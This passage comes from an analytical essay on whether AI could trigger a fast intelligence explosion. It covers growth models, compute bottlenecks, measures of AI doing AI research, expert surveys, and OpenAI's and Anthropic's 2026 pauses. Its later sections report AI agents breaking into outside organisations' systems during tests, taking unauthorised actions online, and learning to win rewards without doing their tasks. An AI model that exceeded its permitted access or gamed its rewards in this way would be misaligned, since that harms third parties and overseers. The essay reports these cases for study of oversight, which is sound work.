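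Even these intervals make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ho and Whitfill had no direct record of research effort, so they counted published papers in each field. That count misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature of language models that owes a lot to work in computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

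They tried a second method, using OpenAI's spending and staff numbers in place of papers. They estimated that between 2022 and 2025 compute grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. They gave compute about two-thirds of the weight among research inputs. If staff account for the remaining third, dividing the growth in software efficiency by the weighted growth in inputs gives an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

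Chan and colleagues also point out that companies were buying far more compute during the years these estimates cover, and that some software improvements help only at large scale. Some of the gains attributed to software may therefore have come from hardware, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make them too low.

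The example's value of λ is also odd, because 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call results like this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either exponent. A reliable ratio would help predict whether growth accelerates, but it would help much less with when, because the timing depends on the difference between λ and β. If we halve both exponents, r stays at 1.39, but the pace takes 32 months to rise tenfold instead of 17, so even someone who knew r exactly could misjudge the time available to respond by more than a year.

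In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that there was about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. A forum version of the paper gives about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. These are judgements made with the help of a model, and they depend on its doubtful inputs.

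### The time it takes to go round the loop

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every software gain took effect immediately. In practice, an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time, and shows that it greatly affects how explosive growth can be.

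Toby Ord also starts with a model in which dA/dt is proportional to a power of A. He calls the exponent r, but it equals 1 + λ − β, not the λ/β that r stands for here, so p is a safer name for it. Both r and p exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values generally differ. In the 17-month example both are about 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1. With the halved exponents, r is still 1.39 but p is about 1.2.

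When p is above 1, the continuous curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that A passes every finite level before a certain date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field literally expects this. Researchers think the curve might fit well for some time before it breaks down.

Ord then replaces the smooth curve with separate rounds. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number can fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on every date, however large the gains are. A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time and the total gain to have no upper limit. Rounds lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total length has no limit. The rounds in Chalmers's speed explosion do shrink fast enough, because each takes half as long as the one before. Ord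 traces that idea back to a 1985 paper by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without any asymptote. If dA/dt equals A × log(A), the exponent of the growth curve grows exponentially, but A is always finite. Ord gives a simpler case, in which some measure of intelligence rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, it eventually outpaces any exponential but never reaches infinity. He thinks this kind of growth is the default once the model includes generation time.

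Giving Chan and colleagues' example a fixed generation time shows how much this matters. (Neither they nor Ord make this calculation.) They note that the main training runs can take three months or more, so we assume that each generation of AI researchers works for three months before its discoveries go into the next. We keep λ, β and the starting pace the same. At month 19, when software quality becomes infinite in the continuous equation, it has risen only about eighteenfold in this version. The pace reaches ten times its starting value at month 27 instead of month 17. Institutions would have ten more months to act, but this would still be an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense.

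In this calculation the gains per generation grow from about 40% in the first to about 250% in the ninth. Ord thinks it quite plausible that each generation would instead bring a fixed percentage improvement. In that case growth is faster than exponential only while the generations are getting shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential at machine speed, and later it levels off as the remaining improvements run out.

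Ord has good reason to expect such a floor. A system can rewrite its scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools) in seconds, but designing better training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would probably soon stop producing gains unless the slower ones kept up.

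He takes little comfort from this, because even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

### Whether the loop can already sustain itself

All of these calculations assume full automation, which hasn't happened. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress has reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it would speed up without more human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This question also applies to partial automation.

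They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is much stricter than Chan and colleagues' compression of years into months. By their definition, a thousandfold speed-up that then levelled off wouldn't be an intelligence explosion at all. (Infinity can also be less dramatic than it sounds. Ord points out that if a system stops making mistakes, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, although its reliability has only reached 100%.)

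Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities around this loop gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

r × (elasticity of research effort to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

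Here r is the same λ/β as before. Under full automation, research labour is proportional to software quality, so the other two terms multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They find that the last elasticity is about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The condition then holds if the remaining elasticity is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

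To see how close the companies are, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, estimates didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. That is well short of 15%, so they conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating on its own.

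They acknowledge that this is a rough calculation. The fourfold figure is self-reported and concerns yet another model (Claude Mythos Preview), and they think it is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, the return would be only about 4% per point.

Other plausible changes push the result the other way. They think the return has probably risen recently, which an average over 16 points can hide. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return over that stretch would be about 19%, above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. One of the estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would roughly double r and lower the threshold to about 7%, although research inputs have also grown faster lately, which would raise it again. So a 9% return against a 15% threshold is weak evidence that self-sustaining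 acceleration hasn't started, and no evidence that it is far off.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones. AI systems might keep getting better at speeding up training, where they can check results quickly, while improving slowly at work without clear right answers. The loop could then accelerate with little effect on most of the economy.

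Even narrow progress might come in spurts. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. AI can then cut the total compute by at most half. A company could see growth accelerate for a while and mistake this for the start of an intelligence explosion, before growth stalls because AI can't improve the other process.

Governments would find a narrow acceleration harder to notice than a broad one, since it might not show up in output or employment figures. It might also be less dangerous, because a system that excels at optimizing code isn't necessarily good at evading the people who run it. But they think narrow progress could spill over into broad progress, for instance if a narrow system discovered a much more efficient way to learn.

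### What could hold the loop back

Compute is the most closely studied bottleneck. AI companies need it for experiments as well as for training their final models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. If a million AI researchers have to share the chips that a thousand human researchers used before, most of them may spend their time waiting to run experiments.

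How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists often describe this with a formula for total research effort, F:

F = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, a is the weight of compute, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one can substitute for the other. Enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute when ρ is above 0, but not when it is below 0. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while K stays fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero and F levels off. With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, the ceiling is 2^5, or 32, times F's starting value. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar limit for the same ρ, with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeding up software progress by a factor of about 30.

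A 30-fold speedup wouldn't last, because once effort has hit its limit, ideas go on getting harder to find and nothing makes up for it. If progress jumped at once to 30 times today's pace, and β had the value from the 17-month example, software quality would rise 32-fold in about seven months, compared with nearly two years at today's rate. But a 512-fold rise would take almost ten years. With these numbers, a government would face several months of extremely fast change and then a long slowdown.

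Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate which case applies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the model and got opposite answers, as Ho and Whitfill report. In the first version, researchers can learn what they need from experiments of any size, and the estimates show that labour is a good substitute for compute. In the second, useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs, and the estimates show that labour and compute are very strong complements. A software-only explosion looks possible only in the first version.

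Ho and Whitfill also work out an intermediate case, in which extra labour always helps but scarce compute reduces the benefit. They multiply r by the share of research effort that doesn't come from compute, which they put at about a third. This lowers their central estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6, well below the threshold. Chan and colleagues don't apply this correction in their 17-month calculation, which they say ignores compute and data. The correction is a strong reason to treat 17 months as a fast scenario rather than a central forecast.

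However, researchers can already predict some features of large training runs from very small ones, and AI systems might find ways to learn more from each experiment. Chan and colleagues think the evidence on compute is mixed. The disagreement is about how well results from small experiments hold at full scale, which AI companies could test.

Tasks that AI can't do might also hold progress back. Thorstad's tenfold limit assumed that a tenth of the work can't speed up at all, but that fraction might shrink. If it falls to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davidson and co-authors, which found that automating both hardware and software fast enough could in principle lead to an explosion despite such tasks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate, or how much they would slow the rest.

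Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once, which the standard equation handles badly. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. With λ = 1.40, a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress almost 16,000-fold, and a doubling that now takes 4.5 months would take about twelve minutes. Nobody could design an experiment, run it and learn from the result that quickly. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by starting their example at today's pace, which leaves out the initial jump in the workforce.

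The equation goes wrong because economists tested it on economies that grow by a few percent a year, where the number of researchers never rises a thousandfold overnight. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the quality of the software limits how much extra research effort can achieve at any one time. This fits the fact that some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that this alternative is harder to estimate from data.

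Progress beyond software often depends on physical experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that look for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but each test takes them just as long. An agent that picks the best option nine times in ten can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so once in ten. When each test takes 100 times as long, as in the physical sciences, even an agent that always picks the best option needs 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting.

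Luuk's simulation assumes that physical experiments have a minimum duration, so it can't be evidence that they do. It shows how much follows if he is right. He also accepts that the limit is weak in purely digital fields, and AI research is mostly digital. Slow experiments are therefore a poor reason to expect a slow software explosion, but a better reason to expect a delay between having a very capable AI system and having the new weapons, factories or medicines it might invent. If losing control depends on such inventions, slow experiments could lengthen T, the time defined earlier until the systems are beyond anyone's control. They wouldn't help much against a system that could escape or take control through computer networks alone.

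### How much time the models leave

If the premise about speed means that an explosion would be over within hours or days, these models give it very little support. The standard equation eventually produces doublings that short, but only just before it reaches infinity, where nobody trusts it. For doublings that short to happen in reality, the whole research process, including training, would have to take hours or less per generation.

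A weaker version of the premise is still plausible. If r is well above 1 after full automation and compute isn't a bottleneck, the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within one to three years. Institutions that take longer than that to respond would be too late. If r is below 1, or compute is a severe bottleneck, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, and even slow institutions might catch up. The available data can't tell us which case applies.

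In the accelerating case, the later a delay comes, the more software also improves during it. In Chan and colleagues' example, software quality rises less than threefold in the first six months, but about fiftyfold in the six months ending with the ninth doubling. A regulator with a fixed six-month procedure would face fairly familiar systems if it began at the start, but completely different ones if it began near the end.

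It may be hard to know when to begin restraining an explosion. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no one can tell from growth over a limited period whether an explosion is under way. Near the threshold, small differences in the true values lead to very different futures, and measurements of AI capability are noisy. He suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, which would show directly whether the rounds were getting shorter.

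All of these forecasts describe what happens if nobody interferes. In the standard equation, research labour follows automatically from software quality, and no government, board or power company can change it. Luuk's simulation includes compulsory authorization delays, which slow the most intelligent agents disproportionately because they waste so little time otherwise, but the delays are fixed in advance and nobody in the simulation decides them. Cunningham and colleagues discuss politics separately from their equations and think that political and social barriers could halt an acceleration. They note that local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

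So the models can't show that intervention would fail, because they don't include it. If anything, the equation makes stopping look easy. Turning off the AI researchers and sending the human ones home would reduce E to zero, and dA/dt would immediately fall to zero too. But A would stay the same, so if a company stopped after five doublings and started again a year later with the same chips, its research would resume at nearly four times the original pace.

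## How fast AI progress is now, and what experts expect

Growth models describe what happens once AI systems do the AI research, so how soon their forecasts could apply depends partly on how close companies are to that point. Most figures on this come from the companies themselves, especially Anthropic. They show AI doing a large and fast-growing share of the work, but it is harder to tell how much this speeds up progress.

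### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. *AI's role in building AI surging?*, published by Mint, reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

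Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution. The index also measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much that work matters. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else went at the old speed, the work as a whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, if people have become the bottleneck. In an October study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic found that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

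The figures for code show larger increases, but they are a weaker guide to the pace of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* puts the share at over 90% for September. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and by the third quarter the average per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If code volume tracked progress, Anthropic's research would have sped up about fivefold in three months, which none of its other figures suggest. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

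Staff also report large gains. The fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation was the median estimate of 130 research employees in March 2026. By October, the figure in informal polls was around twelvefold for people using the best internal model. Even if these guesses are right, there is no agreed way to work out how much such gains speed up AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. A twelvefold gain is well above Redwood's threshold but far below Anthropic's.

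Controlled tests avoid the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than any single result.

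Claude is less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred Claude's only about 20% of the time.

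In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. That same month, the writer Ramez Naam judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat. Both may be right, since a system can become useful for well-defined tasks without getting better at harder ones. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

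### Whether progress has sped up

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace of progress. In its August risk report, the company said its models hadn't reached that threshold, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document released with the model in September, still reported no sustained doubling. But Anthropic's estimates rose from at least 1.5 times the earlier pace in that system card to about 1.7 times in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

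The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training and computing power. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

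METR based its central estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers statistical noise but not the choice of method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

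METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, the pace without AI help would be about 1.2 times the old one instead of 1.9 times. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

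On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this declaration on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about that.

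A doubled pace falls short of an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself, which Cunningham and colleagues doubted in September. But if AI is responsible for most of the doubling, then AI is already speeding up its own development, which is the mechanism behind an explosion, and nobody knows how far that will go.

The pace of AI progress has roughly doubled before without AI doing most of the research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to more use of reinforcement learning. Progress then settled into a new steady trend. It might do so again after the present acceleration, and the first year of data would look much the same whether progress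 was going to settle or keep accelerating.

### Steady trends and sudden scores

Since 2024 the best score on Epoch's public index has risen fairly steadily, by 14 to 16 points a year, but scores on single tests have moved very differently. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

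Ability can rise steadily while a score jumps, because a test score usually follows an S-shaped curve. Write C for a model's ability in index points, D for the ability at which a model would score 50%, and s for how steeply the score climbs around that level:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model far below D fails nearly everything, so even a large gain in ability barely shows. Around D the same gain adds tens of percentage points. If ability rises by 15 points a year, and we choose s and D so that the curve passes through ARC-AGI-3's first and last scores six months apart, it looks like this:

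| Months after the first score | Index points gained | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 63% |
| 8 | 10 | 92% |

This is an illustration, not a fitted model. The best real score after four months was 30%, by Claude Opus 5, so a smooth rise in ability comes fairly close to reproducing the jump. Another possible explanation is that companies trained their models for this kind of task. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

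The index is better for judging whether overall AI progress is speeding up, because it averages many tests whose scores jump at different times. But people usually need warning of a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks or running a research project unaided, and that ability may arrive as suddenly as a single test score can jump. In this example, a government that waited for a clear sign, say a score of 20%, would have about four months before the system scored 90%. The legislature imagined earlier needed two years, so it would face the politically difficult task of acting on the index while the score for the dangerous ability was still close to zero.

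METR devised the time horizon to measure AI ability in units that people understand. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them on a set of tasks. One task, speeding up a program for testing stock-trading strategies, took them about eight hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Anthropic, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic estimates that the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before.

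METR then ran out of tasks long enough to test the best models. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it regards measurements above that level as unreliable with its current task set. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to make because somebody has to do each one to find out how long it takes. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to a working month in a little over a year, and METR would need people to spend months on single tasks. The clearest public measure of AI progress therefore became unreliable for the best models just as Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up.

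The Epoch index has a milder form of the same problem. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, most of the available tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. Bowne-Anderson also reports that Anthropic attributed the upward bend at that model to advances by human researchers.

That bend is the closest the index has come to a discontinuity, but its size depends heavily on where the break is placed. In *Over eight months of progress in two*, growth on Anthropic's version roughly doubles, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5. If it comes one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, growth roughly quadruples, from 15.7 to 67.4. An analyst could have reported either result in April, but by October METR's estimate was close to the lower figure.

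In a study of nearly forty technological trends, AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the past and measured each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, each brought more than a hundred years of progress on at least one measure. Another 53 brought smaller or less certain jumps of at least ten years. About a third of the trends had a jump of more than a hundred years, but that share overstates how common such large jumps are, because the researchers had looked for trends in which someone already suspected a jump.

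Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points above Opus 4.6, a model two months older, while the old trend implied a gain of under 3. That put it four months ahead of schedule, or nearly seven using the steeper line. Both figures are far below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a discontinuity. So far, the record gives some support to Christiano's case against expecting one. But ten years is a demanding standard for a field in which seven months is a long time, and history also shows that very large jumps occasionally happen.

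### What experts expect

AI Impacts has also asked AI researchers how likely it is that an argument for an intelligence explosion is "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could, in less than five years, make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". In the 2016 survey, which went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 12% answered "quite likely", 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". A much larger survey in 2023 had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, but only some of them got this question. Slightly more than half of those who were asked it gave the argument at least an even chance, and under a third called it likely or quite likely.

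Researchers were split in much the same way seven years apart, which is a reason not to treat an explosion as a fringe idea or a settled forecast. But the question assumes that AI already does nearly all research, and it asks about technology as a whole, where factories and clinical trials could slow progress even if AI itself improved quickly. A researcher could therefore reject the argument and still expect software to improve ten times faster. The 2023 answers were also given before AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them.

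The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, a system has to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An intelligence explosion might need much less, since a system could automate AI research while still being bad at legal work, so these dates are not forecasts of when an explosion would start.

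The institute also thinks that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. People closer to the companies have underestimated it too. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A few underestimates don't prove that the next forecast will also be too slow, but a government shouldn't treat the median date as a deadline.

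Surveys show what informed people believe and how much they disagree. Most respondents have no access to the data that would reveal how strong the feedback is, so their answers can't establish it. These questions are also about what AI will do, not whether a company or government could stop it, so even a unanimous answer wouldn't settle whether restraint is possible.

### Who could see an explosion start

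Outsiders can easily miss an acceleration because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in the Indian Express, lists three unreleased models that METR examined, whose training runs finished between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could attribute the recent rise to a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the underlying rate. That explanation fails once the internal models are included. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's previous one because it included newer, unreleased models.

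Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that most of the research happens inside the leading companies, so outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge the pace. Yet Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

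That second reason is a serious one. Evidence of what is driving an acceleration also shows, to some extent, how to produce one, so publishing everything could bring an explosion closer. But this is an argument only against publication, and a company could still show the same evidence in confidence to a government or to auditors, as Anthropic did with METR. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and third-party auditors, since existing rules either don't adequately cover internal research or don't specify what companies must measure.

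The warning time W currently differs between institutions. A company might notice the change when its newest model finishes training, while a government that relies on public information would find out months later, and only if the company chose to disclose it. An explosion could therefore begin gradually and still take a government by surprise. That surprise would come from secrecy, which laws and agreements can reduce, rather than from the nature of superhuman intelligence.

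It would help to know what share of technical advances AI produces, how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient and how companies divide their research budgets between people and compute. Cunningham and colleagues say companies could feasibly publish all three figures. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic says it will keep publishing its automation measurements to narrow the gap between what the companies know about their own development and what the public knows.

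Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI released a record of how its models' perplexity had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using perplexity to pace AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI's figures cover pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and doesn't depend on a supply of hard tasks, which ran out for METR's time horizons. But the pretraining figures would miss gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning, which Epoch linked to the acceleration of 2024.

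## What happened when AI companies paused work in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their AI development. No government ordered them to, and their rivals carried on. The pauses are therefore direct evidence on whether competition prevents anyone from holding back. They also provide real figures for how long a company takes to notice a problem and act on it.

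### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other projects one at a time to decide which could restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

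On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, which it hadn't yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI now delayed parts of Astra's development and release too. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

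OpenAI made these decisions itself. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release.

OpenAI's smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he still expected to release a new model soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (刘 [Liu], 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run, so the training pause mostly delayed Astra's successors.

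OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its expanded monitoring also uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. That expense will continue for as long as OpenAI keeps monitoring, so over a year it may well exceed the expense of the two-week pause.

### Anthropic before and after its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic announced the findings on 30 July. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet.

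Anthropic then halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly halted its own evaluations too. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the sets of tasks on which a model practises, for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the evaluations and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments still awaited human review. Anthropic didn't say how much of its training the pause had affected. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the pause seemed smaller than OpenAI's.

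Halting evaluations stops models from escaping during tests, but companies also use those tests to find out what their models can do. A long halt would leave everyone less informed about whether training should stop.

Anthropic had held back some work before these incidents came to light. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. By spring, staff were producing new training environments faster than the company could check them. In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month, and it flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped work on most new features.

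The April freeze is closer than the summer pauses to the restraint an intelligence explosion would require. Anthropic acted because development was outrunning its checks, and it didn't wait for outsiders to be harmed. But it froze the environments, not the training. It also focused its security work in the wrong place, and later conceded that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran. In a September follow-up, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't warned of misalignment this severe. A pause gives people time to fix problems they know about, but Anthropic didn't yet know about this one when it froze the environments.

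### OpenAI's September pause and the shelved model

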